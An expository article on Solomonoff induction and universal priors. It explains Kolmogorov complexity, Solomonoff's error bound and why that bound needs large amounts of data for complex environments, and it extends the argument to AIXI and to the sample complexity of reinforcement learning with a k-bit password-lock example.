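# Why universal priors give little practical guidance when the true environment is complex

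## Universal priors and what they promise

A universal prior assigns a starting degree of belief to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more belief in hypotheses that need shorter programs. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and forecasting from such a prior is now called Solomonoff induction. If any computable process generates the data, the forecasts provably converge on that process's probabilities.

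Suppose a forecaster has four hundred monthly sales figures and wants to predict the next one. The theorem applies if something computable generates the figures, but it offers almost no help in choosing a model or judging whether four hundred figures are many or few. This is mainly because convergence can be slow, and how long it takes depends on the length of the program needed to describe the process behind the data.

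### Environments, programs and the mixture

The standard setting is a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time. Before each bit, the forecaster states a probability for 0 and a probability for 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this setting also covers classification, regression and most everyday forecasting, because each can be recast as guessing the next item in a coded history.

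An environment is a probability distribution over such sequences. It fixes the probability of each possible next observation given any history. A fair coin is an environment that gives heads probability one half after any history. An ordered deck of cards is an environment that gives the next card probability 1 and every other card 0. The true environment, written μ, is the distribution that actually generates the observations.

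If a program can calculate an environment's probabilities, the program can stand in for the environment, and "every computable hypothesis" becomes "every program of the right kind". Programs need a language. The theory fixes one by choosing a reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer able to imitate any other. (The choice is harmless in the long run and much less harmless with little data.)

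The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine U:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate Kolmogorov complexity with two numbers, each a thousand digits long. One consists entirely of 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, and the shortest program for it has to contain the digits themselves. The definition extends to environments, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities.

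The universal prior gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so every additional bit of description halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. Rathmanner and Hutter see this prior as reconciling two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations, because no computable environment gets weight zero, and Occam's advice to prefer simple explanations, because simple environments get nearly all the weight.

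Averaging all the environments under these weights gives the universal mixture, ξ:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that environment ν assigns to the sequence x. The probability that the next bit is a, given x, is forecast as ξ(xa) / ξ(x). This is Bayes' rule, which shifts influence on the forecast toward environments that gave high probability to the data so far.

A second definition agrees with ξ(x) up to a constant factor. It is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when coin flips determine each bit of its program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs dominate even though the definition includes no explicit preference for simplicity.

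### Three hypotheses and thirty bits

The real mixture has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show the mechanism. Let the data be the block 00010100 repeated over and over, and let the candidates be these, with description lengths invented for the purpose:

- the coin (5 bits): every bit is a fair toss;
- the gap rule (10 bits): every odd-numbered bit is 0, and the even-numbered bits are fair tosses;
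- the loop (20 bits): the block 00010100 repeats for ever.

The prior weights are 1/32, 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. Each new bit halves the coin's weight, because the coin gave that bit probability one half. The gap rule's weight halves only at the even-numbered bits. The loop's weight stays the same, because the loop gave every bit probability 1. The shares, rescaled so that each row adds up to 100 per cent, change as follows.

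| Bits seen | Coin | Gap rule | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.97% | 3.03% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 49.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 30 | 0.003% | 3.03% | 96.97% |

The correct hypothesis starts with a probability of about 1 in 34,000 but eventually becomes the most probable. After eleven bits, the mixture gives the correct value of the twelfth, 1, a probability of only 51 per cent. By the thirty-second bit, the correct value gets 98 per cent. The gap rule, which is wrong but shorter, leads or ties for first place from bit 10 to bit 20. If the repeating block had been long enough to need a 200-bit program, the gap rule would have kept its lead until bit 380.

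### Counting the cost of ignorance

We can compare forecasters by their log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and 0 for a probability of 1. Over the thirty observations above, the total loss is 30 bits for the coin, 0 for the loop, and 15.0 for the mixture of the three, with 9.0 of those 15.0 bits coming from the first ten observations.

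Regret is the extra loss compared with a benchmark, usually a forecaster who knows the true environment. The three-way mixture's regret relative to the loop is 15.0 bits after thirty observations. It never exceeds 15.04 bits, the loop's starting share converted into bits, however long the sequence runs. For the universal mixture, the corresponding limit is about K(μ) bits, and the whole theory depends on this bound.

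Where the environment is random, regret varies with luck, and one takes the average. The expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(μ‖ξ) = Σ μ(x) · log₂( μ(x) / ξ(x) )

A forecaster who always assigns heads a probability of three quarters when the coin is fair loses 1.21 bits per toss on average, while one who knows the coin is fair loses 1 bit. The difference, 0.21 bits per toss, is the KL divergence.

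### A complex sequence is not a complex environment

If you toss a fair coin a million times, the complexity of the recorded results is almost certainly close to a million bits. This is because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit sequences, so fewer than one in a thousand of these sequences has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. But the environment that produced the record is about as simple as an environment can be. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) specifies it in one line by giving every sequence of t bits probability 2^(−t).

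The universal mixture performs very well here. It cannot predict the tosses, and its log loss is about a million bits, but a forecaster who knows the coin is fair has nearly the same loss, so the mixture's regret is tiny.

The same record could also come from a different environment, a machine that deterministically reads out a stored table of exactly those million bits. K(μ) is then about a million. A forecaster who knew the machine would have lost nothing, so the mixture's regret is also about a million bits. Blind guessing would lose the same amount. Only more data, such as a second reading of the table, could show which of the two environments produced the record.

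This contrast draws on two theories of information. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that Shannon's theory measures the information in an outcome by its probability under a chosen source, whereas Kolmogorov's measures the information in a single string without reference to a source. The guarantee for Solomonoff induction depends on the complexity of the source, so a forecaster cannot tell whether it applies usefully from how messy or tidy the data look alone.

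"High complexity" also has meaning only relative to the amount of data. Rathmanner and Hutter describe an environment that shows the same picture again and again, where the picture takes about a million bits to describe. This environment is hopelessly complex to someone who has seen a thousand bits of it but simple to someone who has seen a billion, since everything after the first showing is repetition. K(μ) is fixed while the data keep growing, so every computable environment eventually becomes simple in this sense. A theorem about the limit can therefore include them all, but a forecaster with only four hundred sales figures can't wait for that limit.

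### What "uncomputable" means here

Nobody can run the universal mixture, however fast their computer. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end would take far too long in practice, but it exists and would eventually finish. By contrast, no program can compute K correctly for every string in finite time.

One can search for the shortest program that prints a string by running more and more programs for more and more steps, keeping the shortest that has printed it so far. The result never gets worse, but some shorter program is always still running, and no general method can determine whether it will eventually print the string or run forever. This is the halting problem, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives as the reason why neither the mixture nor any good approximation to it is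 computable.

ξ(x) can likewise be approximated from below, a property called semicomputability. Leon Lang notes in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that there is often no way to know how good the approximation is at a given stage. Solomonoff maintained that incomputability in no way inhibits practical prediction, in the abstract of a 2009 paper included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*.

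### The promise, and the claim to have solved induction

The theory began more modestly than its reputation suggests. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed several models of prediction, one of them equivalent to a Bayesian method with prior probabilities set by the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. He acknowledged that he had few rigorous results. The mathematician Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the framework rigorous around 1970.

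Solomonoff showed in his convergence theorem, published in 1978, that if μ is computable, the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected sum over the whole infinite sequence, and that K(μ) limits how large this sum can be. Kolmogorov had reached the complexity measure independently. Gács and Vitányi write in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* that Solomonoff's papers apparently drew little attention until Kolmogorov began to refer to them in 1968, which is how the measure came to be named after Kolmogorov.

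Because of the 1978 theorem, some authors hold that the problem of induction, David Hume's question of what justifies inferring the future from the past, has been solved. Hutter (2007) argued in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework. Bayes' rule describes how to revise beliefs but not which hypotheses to consider or how much to believe each at the start, and on Hutter's account the universal prior supplies both. Rathmanner and Hutter went further and claimed that Solomonoff solved inductive reasoning in the same sense that classical logic solved deductive reasoning. Sterkenburg, a critic of the programme, quotes similar verdicts from Li and Vitányi's standard textbook (2019) and from a machine-learning paper by Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024).

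The claim is less settled than this list suggests. Hutter himself conceded in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that the arguments were probably not yet enough to convince the scientific world. Sterkenburg objects that any method one can actually run must favour some patterns over others, and that an ideal nobody can run does not change this. Even in the newest defence, Ebtekar and colleagues say that Solomonoff induction competes with every computable learner only up to "constants", which become large when the rival is a specialised method with background information, as a working forecaster's method usually is.

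Part of the dispute is about what should count as a solution. The 1978 theorem provides one method that ends up right in every computable world, but a forecaster has to predict from limited data, and in modern restatements of the theorem the guarantee depends on having enough of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that accurate prediction follows after "a sufficient number of observations". Goldberg and colleagues specify that the method works once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it. Lang thinks the theorem does resolve the old sceptical puzzles, but he suggests that the shorter the history of observations, the more one should trust the priors that evolution has built into human heads, since these may suit the actual universe better than Solomonoff's.

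## The error bound and the amount of data it needs

The proof of the 1978 theorem shows how the number of observations needed depends on K(μ). The first of its four simple steps discards nearly the whole mixture, which makes the theorem very general but sometimes very loose.

### Deriving the bound

The mixture's probability for a string x is a sum with one term for each environment, and no term is negative. One of the terms belongs to the true environment. If we drop all the others, the sum can only shrink, so

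ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

for every string x. If K(μ) is 10 bits, the mixture gives the data at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the true environment gives them, whether there are ten bits of data or ten billion.

Rearranging and taking logarithms turns this into a fact about loss:

log₂( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ K(μ)

The left side is the mixture's regret on x, so the regret is at most K(μ) bits on every string. Its average over n-bit strings generated by μ is the KL divergence D(μ‖ξ), which is therefore also at most K(μ). This bound does not grow with n.

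The third step divides the total divergence among the individual forecasts. A string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, and logarithms turn products into sums. The divergence over n bits therefore equals the sum of the expected divergences between the two forecasts for each bit.

The last step goes from log loss to errors in probability. Suppose μ gives the next bit a probability y of being 1, and the mixture gives it z. A standard inequality limits the squared error, summed over the two symbols:

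(y − z)² + ((1 − y) − (1 − z))² ≤ ln 2 · (KL divergence between the two forecasts, in bits)

For a fair coin and a forecast of three quarters, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.144. Adding up all the steps gives Solomonoff's bound:

expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 · K(μ)

*Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) gives a limit half as large because it counts only the error in the probability of a 1. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) sums the error over all symbols, as here, and still uses this total as its main measure of how well a predictor does.

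Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the mixture's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff scales them up so that they add up to 1. This can only raise the probabilities, so the first inequality still holds.

In the earlier example with the coin, the gap rule and the loop, the loop's starting share corresponded to 15.04 bits, so the bound limits the total squared error to 10.4 however long the sequence runs. The actual total is 6.6.

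### From a finite total to convergence

Infinitely many non-negative numbers can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero. The expected squared errors have a finite sum, so they go to zero, and the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

One can also count the bad forecasts. Let K(μ) be 1,000 bits, so that the total squared error is at most 693. Every forecast that misses a symbol's true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so there can be no more than about 69,300 such forecasts on average. Hutter (2003), in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives the general rule, which is that the expected number of misses larger than ε is at most K(μ) · ln 2 / ε². (With only two symbols, a miss on one is an equal miss on the other, which halves the count.)

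These are averages, but the error in a single run is unlikely to be much larger. For a closely related measure of error, Hutter cites a result he and Muchnik published in 2004, which shows that the probability of the total exceeding its limit by c is at most about e^(−c/2). The probability of exceeding it by 20 is less than 1 in 20,000.

Because the total error is finite and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, the errors on individual bits must decrease faster than 1/n at most steps, but not at every step. Suppose errors occur only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with sizes 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their sum is finite, yet the error at step 1,024 is 1/100, about ten times 1/n. Solomonoff concluded that the errors must decrease faster than 1/n, without allowing for such exceptions. Rathmanner and Hutter are more careful and claim the 1/n rate for all but a vanishing fraction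 of steps.

### When the bound is vacuous

Blind guessing, which gives every bit a probability of one half, loses exactly 1 bit per step. If the source is deterministic, a forecaster who knows it loses nothing, so blind guessing has a regret of n bits after n steps. The theorem limits the mixture's regret to K(μ) bits. This limit is better than blind guessing's regret only once n exceeds K(μ).

Squared error gives a slightly later threshold. Blind guessing against a deterministic source has a squared error of 0.5 at every step, so Solomonoff's bound is lower than the total error of blind guessing only once n exceeds about 1.4 · K(μ).

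Past these thresholds the bound is no longer trivial, but it does not yet guarantee good forecasts. Suppose someone wants an average squared error below 0.01. On a deterministic source, a forecaster that always gives the correct bit a probability of 93 per cent has an error of roughly 0.01. The theorem guarantees an average below 0.01 when K(μ) · ln 2 / n is below 0.01, so n has to be more than about 69 times K(μ).

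The table shows the largest average squared error that the theorem allows, for sources of four complexities and four amounts of data. "Vacuous" means that blind guessing against a deterministic source does at least as well as the theorem guarantees.

| K(μ) in bits | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 10 million | n = 100 billion | n needed for less than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.0007 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | 6,900 |
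| 10,000 | vacuous | 0.069 | 0.0007 | under 0.00001 | 690,000 |
| 1 million | vacuous | vacuous | 0.069 | under 0.00001 | 69 million |
| 1 billion | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | 0.007 | 69 billion |

The four hundred monthly sales figures from the earlier example, stored as 16-bit numbers, make 6,400 bits of data. For that much data, the theorem guarantees an average squared error below 0.01 only if the program for the true source is shorter than about 92 bits, or eleven characters of text, and few models of a business are that short.

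Noise increases the amount of data needed before the bound is useful. Suppose a rule determines, at each step, which of the two bits has a probability of three quarters. A forecaster who knows the rule still loses 0.81 bits per step on average. Blind guessing loses 1 bit per step, so its regret grows by only 0.19 bits per step. The bound of K(μ) bits on the mixture's regret is therefore no lower than the regret of blind guessing until n passes about 5.3 · K(μ).

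Forecasters also cannot tell which row of the table applies to them. Solomonoff concedes that they normally do not know the complexity of the source, and he finds it unsurprising that a source with a long description needs more data. They can find an upper limit on the complexity of a particular hypothesis by writing a program for it and counting the bits. But the theorem's bound depends on the complexity of the true environment, and a forecaster who knew the true environment would not need the mixture.

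### A limit on the total, with no timetable

Even with plenty of data, we cannot tell from the theorem when the errors will come. Consider a source that produces a trillion 0s and then only 1s. A trillion has a short description, so the source has a short program. Suppose that program takes 40 bits, the program for endless 0s takes 10, and there are no other hypotheses (the lengths are invented). Both hypotheses give each of these 0s a probability of 1, so their relative weights do not change over the first trillion steps. The true source still has only about a billionth of the mixture's weight when the first 1 arrives. The mixture has a log loss of 30 bits on that 1 and predicts every later bit correctly.

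The theorem holds throughout, since the total regret is 30 bits and the limit is 40. But a forecaster who checked the mixture's record just before the switch would have found a trillion almost perfect forecasts.

The full mixture of hypotheses behaves in much the same way. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) uses a sequence that switches from zeros to ones at time N to prove that the loss at the switch is at least about K(N) bits. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* makes the general point that the number of large misses is limited, but one can say nothing about when they occur.

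In a more everyday example from Solomonoff, someone asks the system questions about algebra until its errors are small, then switches to linguistics, and the errors jump. He explains that the description length "suddenly increases", because a source that covers both subjects needs a longer program than one that covers only algebra. This is slightly misleading, because K(μ) is a fixed number. If the source was always going to switch to linguistics, its K(μ) was large from the start, and the small errors on algebra gave no sign of that.

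Is there any guarantee for one particular forecast? For computable sequences Hutter derived one, and he described it as essentially the only one he could find. Up to constant factors, the probability that the mixture gives to the wrong bit at step n lies between these limits:

2^(−K(n)) ≤ probability of the wrong bit ≤ 2^(2K(μ)) · 2^(−K(n))

For most numbers n, the complexity K(n) is at least log₂ n, so the factor 2^(−K(n)) is at most 1/n.

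The other factor in the upper limit, 2^(2K(μ)), is a problem because it grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment and does not depend on n. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, this factor is 2^200, so the upper limit drops below 1 only when K(n) exceeds 200, which requires an n of nearly sixty digits. By contrast, the bound on total log loss for the same source becomes informative after 100 steps. Rathmanner and Hutter accordingly say that this kind of bound gives only a very weak guarantee for complex strings.

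A round number such as 1,000,000 has a much shorter program than a patternless number of similar size, such as 982,093. The lower limit therefore implies that the mixture gives a higher probability to a zero after 1,000,000 ones in a row than after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum of these probabilities over the whole sequence is finite, so such increases cannot be both large and frequent. The upper limit also rises at round numbers. It still tends to zero, because only finitely many numbers have programs below any given length, but no general method can calculate the step after which it stays below a chosen level.

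Narrower assumptions give better guarantees. If the data are independent tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and the prior covers only such coins, the expected error at step n is at most roughly the complexity of the bias divided by n. This bound applies to a particular forecast, but it requires ruling out nearly everything the universal mixture allows. Hutter thinks the assumption suits coins, dice and balls from an urn, but finds it more than questionable for sunrises.

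### Counting wrong guesses

Often the forecaster has to commit to a 0 or a 1, and what matters is how many of these guesses are wrong. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, analysed a forecaster who always names the bit to which the mixture gives the higher probability. He compared it with a forecaster who does the same with the true probabilities. If E is the expected number of wrong guesses that the informed forecaster makes in the first n steps, then

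extra wrong guesses < H + √(4·E·H + H²)

where H is the KL divergence in natural units, and so at most about K(μ) · ln 2.

For a deterministic source, E = 0, so the bound reduces to 2H, which is at most about 1.4 · K(μ) wrong guesses over the whole infinite sequence. A simpler argument lowers this limit to K(μ). The guess is the bit with the higher probability under the mixture, so when it is wrong, the correct bit had a probability of at most one half and the mixture lost at least 1 bit. Its total loss on a deterministic source is at most K(μ) bits, so it makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses. Blind guessing is wrong half the time, so this limit guarantees an improvement over it only once n exceeds about 2 · K(μ).

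With a noisy source, E keeps growing with n, so the square-root term eventually becomes the largest in Hutter's bound. The bound on extra wrong guesses then grows roughly in proportion to √n, although the extra error rate still goes to zero.

Suppose that K(μ) is 1,000 bits and that noise makes even the informed forecaster guess wrong a third of the time. After 10,000 steps, the informed forecaster has made about 3,330 wrong guesses, and the bound allows the mixture another 3,810. The total of 7,140 is more than the roughly 5,000 wrong guesses expected from tossing a coin. After a million steps, the bound allows an error rate of 36.4 per cent, against 33.3 per cent for the informed forecaster, which is a useful guarantee. The bound falls below the coin's error rate at about n = 42 · K(μ), compared with 2 · K(μ) for the noiseless source.

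Hutter worked out what this means for a gambler. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white, and chooses which to throw by a fixed rule. Each round costs the player $3, and a correct guess of the colour pays $5, so the player makes money in the long run if fewer than 40 per cent of the guesses are wrong. A player who knows the dealer's rule guesses wrong a third of the time and earns 33 cents a round on average.

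A player who uses the mixture must first learn the rule. From the error bound, Hutter calculated that this player can expect to be in profit after 330 · ln 2 · K(μ) rounds, or about 229 rounds for each bit of complexity. That is roughly 4,600 rounds if the rule and the dice take 20 bits to describe, and 2.3 million if they take 10,000 bits. Hutter attributes the large multiplier to noise, because the profit per round is small compared with the swings, so the rule is hard to detect. He also notes that 229 rounds per bit is an upper limit, and the player may profit sooner.

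In the 2003 paper, Hutter extended the result from wrong guesses to any loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The formula is the same, with total loss in place of the number of wrong guesses. The extended result covers many practical decisions, but only those where the forecaster's choice does not affect what happens next.

### Good forecasts under a vacuous bound

The mixture may predict well even where the table marks the bound "vacuous". The bound comes from dropping every term of the mixture except one, but the mixture uses all its terms to make forecasts, and the dropped ones may account for most of its accuracy.

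Chernov and colleagues give a larger version of the repeating picture. Each observation is a full-colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, and the same image appears every time. If the image has no pattern, K(μ) is about 6.3 million bits, and Solomonoff's bound allows a total squared error of 4.4 million. Any sensible forecaster would predict the repetition after a few images, and the mixture does too, so its actual total squared error is a small constant.

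The mixture loses about 6.3 million bits of log loss, nearly all of them on the first image, which it could not have predicted. But a single forecast can add at most 2 to the total squared error, however surprising the outcome. The log-loss bound is therefore almost exact here, while the squared-error bound derived from it is too high by a factor of more than a million.

To deal with such cases, Chernov and colleagues proved a bound on the errors still to come. After n observations x, and up to an additive constant,

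expected future squared error ≤ ( K(μ | x) + K(n) ) · ln 2

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it has x as an input. One showing of the image supplies everything there is to know about the source, so K(μ | x) is close to zero from then on, and so is K(n) for n = 1.

The source that switches from zeros to ones shows why the bound needs a term like K(n). Just before the switch at time N, the forecaster has seen exactly N zeros. A program given those zeros can find the switching time by counting them, so K(μ | x) is tiny and cannot account for the roughly K(N) bits the mixture is about to lose. Chernov and colleagues replace K(n) with a smaller term in a second bound, but this requires a stricter definition of K(μ | x) that prevents a program from exploiting the length of the history. To use either bound, the forecaster needs to know how much the past reveals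 about the true environment, which is usually in doubt.

The mixture can also forecast almost perfectly from the first bit in cases where the table lists the bound as vacuous. For example, a source might produce a million fair coin tosses and then read out a stored table of a billion patternless bits. K(μ) is about a billion, so the theorem's bound is still vacuous after a million bits. But the mixture also contains the plain fair coin, which has a very short program and gives those first million bits the same probability as the true source does. The mixture's regret over the million tosses is therefore at most the few bits it takes to describe a coin. If the source reads out the table from the first bit instead, K(μ) hardly changes, but the regret grows by about 1 bit per step, as with the earlier stored table, and no other method can avoid this for most such tables.

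## Why no method learns every complex environment quickly

A better prior would not eliminate the errors a forecaster makes while learning patternless bits. A simple counting argument shows that every forecaster must make such errors on average, even one that no computer could run.

### The price of k unknown bits

Suppose a source prints k bits chosen by fair coin tosses, then zeros forever. During the first k steps, the earlier bits give no information about the next one, so any guess is wrong with probability one half. Averaged over the 2^k possible sources, every forecaster makes k/2 wrong guesses in these steps. So for each forecaster, at least one source causes at least k/2 wrong guesses. A program for any of these sources needs only the k bits, their number and an instruction to print zeros afterwards, so the source's complexity K(μ) is at most slightly more than k.

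If the forecaster guesses by a fixed rule, a worse source is one whose first k bits are each the opposite of the forecaster's guess. All k guesses are then wrong, and the program that generates the source is no longer than before. Guessing from the universal mixture produces at most K(μ) errors on a deterministic source, so this upper limit is nearly exact for some sources of every complexity.

The same holds for log loss. A forecaster's probabilities for the 2^k strings add up to at most 1, and the average loss is smallest when they are all equal, at 2^(−k) each. The average loss is therefore at least k bits. The mixture loses at most K(μ) bits, which is k plus a small overhead.

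Another prior can redistribute these losses but not reduce their average. To save 20 bits on a particular string, a forecaster must give it about a million times its equal share of the probability, and at most one string in a million can have that much. Such a prior is useful to a forecaster who has a reason to expect those strings, but a forecaster without one is only guessing that they will occur.

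Learning theory generalizes this result. For some classes of hypotheses, the best method makes at most a fixed number of errors, whichever hypothesis is true. For the class of sequences with k free bits followed by zeros, that limit is k for deterministic methods. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible* proves that a learner can make finitely many errors on every hypothesis in a collection exactly when the collection is a countable union of such classes. The computable sequences meet this condition, so a learner can make finitely many errors on each of them. But the limits for the classes they contain grow without bound, so no single limit holds for all computable sequences.

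For prediction, the linear dependence on K(μ) comes from the problem itself, and Solomonoff's method is close to the best possible. Learning is much harder for an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

### A lock with a k-bit password

The standard ideal of such an agent is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It puts a universal prior on all computable environments that respond to actions, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions that maximize expected reward. Like the universal mixture, AIXI is uncomputable, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the big crux.

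Suppose AIXI, or any other agent, faces a lock with a k-bit password and types one bit per step. After k bits, a wrong password resets the lock and gives no reward, while the right one opens it and gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The program for this environment consists of the lock's rules and the password, so K(μ) is again about k.

If all 2^k passwords are equally likely, an agent can do no better than try them one by one without repeats, which takes about 2^(k−1) tries on average. The table compares this with a forecaster who watches someone else type the same k bits.

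| k | Forecaster's wrong guesses (average) | Agent's tries (average) | Time at one try per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 512 | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 524,000 | 6 days |
| 40 | 20 | 550 billion | 17,000 years |
| 60 | 30 | 580 million billion | 18 billion years |

The forecaster and the agent trying passwords both have to learn the same k bits. Each bit the forecaster sees rules out half of the remaining passwords, even if the forecaster predicted it wrongly, while a failed try rules out only one.

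The agent's forecasts are excellent throughout, even while it earns no reward. With a 20-bit lock, it gives failure a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent on the first try. If the lock opens halfway through the list, after six days without reward, the half a million failures together add 1 bit of log loss and the success adds 19, for a total of 20 bits, as the prediction theorem requires.

According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), AIXI learns to predict what follows from the actions it takes. But to choose well, it also has to know what would follow from the actions it doesn't take, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover those.

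The lock becomes easy to open if it clicks after every correct bit. This change barely lengthens the lock's program, but the agent now learns each bit as it types it and makes only k/2 mistakes on average. The two locks have nearly the same complexity but very different search times, so no formula that depends on K(μ) alone can estimate both times well.

### Hutter's exponential bound

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper that introduced AIXI, already described this difficulty. Hutter considered environments in which one complex action is always correct and all the others are always wrong. For any agent choosing among N actions, there is an environment in this class where it fails N − 1 times, and N is about 2^K(μ). He concluded that 2^K(μ) is the best error bound one can expect that depends only on K(μ), and that this bound is trivial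 because the interesting part of an agent's life is far shorter than 2^K(μ) steps.

Hutter then proved a bound of this size for a much easier task. AIXI has to guess the next bit of a deterministic computable sequence, looks only one step ahead, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Since there are only two options, the reward reveals the true bit, and a forecaster using the ordinary mixture would make at most K(μ) errors. For AIXI he could show only that

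number of errors < 2^(K(μ) + c)

where c is a constant that depends on the reference machine.

The proof follows the probability that AIXI's mixture gives to the rewards received so far. This probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero, and each error lowers it by at least 2^(−K(μ) − c), so the number of errors is limited. In ordinary prediction, each error at least halves the corresponding probability, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than 1. AIXI compares the probability of a reward after guessing 0 with the probability of a reward after guessing 1. Under its prior, these two probabilities need not add up to 1, so the halving argument fails.

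For a sequence of complexity 20, the exponential bound allows about a million errors and a linear bound would allow 20, ignoring the constant. Hutter wrote that AIXI would not be sufficient for realistic applications if the exponential bound were sharp. He had a "strong feeling", supported by what he called weak arguments, that a bound proportional to K(μ) exists, and he had been unable to construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than that. He hoped for such a bound only in sequence prediction, because his example of the one correct action had already ruled it out for agents in general.

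Hutter also noted that even an exponential bound could be useful if the agent's early observations x reveal most of what there is to know about the environment. For the remaining steps, K(μ | x) then replaces K(μ), much as in the bound on future prediction errors, and 2^K(μ | x) may be small. If a note with the password hangs beside the 60-bit lock, the agent only needs to work out what the note means. Hutter argued on this basis that AIXI can learn quickly from a teacher. This argument requires that someone or something has put the information where the agent will see it.

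### Counting environments

Later work measured an agent's learning time by its sample complexity, which is a bound on the number of steps at which the agent acts worse than nearly optimally. The bound must hold with high probability in every environment of a given class. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) constructed an algorithm for any finite class of N environments.

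The algorithm keeps a list of the environments that are still plausible. At each step it looks for a plan about which two of them disagree substantially. If it finds one, it follows that plan for a while and compares the reward with what each of the two had predicted, and it strikes out an environment whose predictions have been too far off for too long. If it finds none, it follows the plan that is best in the first environment on its list, which must then be nearly best in all of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample complexity is at most proportional to

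N / ( ε² · (1 − γ)³ )

where ε is the shortfall in value that counts as nearly optimal, and γ is the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay.

Lattimore and colleagues also described a class of environments in which one of N actions is slightly better than the rest. For this class, no algorithm can improve on this formula by more than logarithmic factors. The dependence on N matters for universal priors because up to about 2^K environments have programs of at most K bits, so a learning time proportional to N is exponential in K. They also report that no agent has a finite sample complexity for the class of all computable environments.

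Some classes of environments are far easier to learn than their size suggests. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments built from "laws", each of which predicts only part of what the agent will observe. For example, a panel might have 20 switches and 20 lamps, where each lamp either copies its own switch or does the opposite. There are about a million such panels but only 40 laws, two for each lamp. For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter proved error bounds proportional to the number of laws. In this example, the agent can learn how all 20 lamps work by looking at the panel once.

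The clicking lock is easy for the same reason. The silent lock cannot be divided this way because its only response depends on all k bits together. To use the improved bound, one must know beforehand that the environment consists of parts and that the agent can observe them separately, and a universal prior includes neither assumption.

Another approach is to replace the number of environments with a measure of the agent's uncertainty. *Entropic Regret I* gives a bound for deterministic environments that multiplies the entropy of the prior by a dimension of the hypothesis class. For a lock with 2^k equally likely passwords, the entropy is only k bits, but finding the password still takes about 2^(k−1) tries, so the dimension has to account for nearly all of them.

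### Kosoy's diagnosis

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, uses almost the same lock in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 survey of open problems. In reinforcement learning, regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true environment. Kosoy asks whether this regret could be limited, up to constants and logarithms, by

K^α · τ^β · T^δ, with δ < 1

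where T is the number of steps and τ is the environment's diameter, roughly the time needed to get from any state to any other with the best plan. Such a bound would be reasonable, because K measures how much the agent has to learn and τ how long a mistake takes to repair.

The lock shows that this is impossible. K is about k, and so is τ, because an agent that knows the password can always open the lock within about k steps. Take k = 40, with α = β = 1 and δ = 1/2. After 22 trillion steps, the average length of a search, the agent has lost about 22 trillion units of reward, but the formula's limit is under 8 billion. With other exponents the formula still fails, but at a different password length.

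Kosoy traces the problem to how the universal prior weights families of environments. Adding n hard-coded bits to a short program template, such as the rules of a lock, gives 2^n different environments. If the template takes ℓ bits, each environment has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ−n), ignoring the few bits needed to state n. Together they have a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), however large n is. So a single environment with a thousand hard-coded bits has negligible weight, but its family may have as much weight as a very simple hypothesis.

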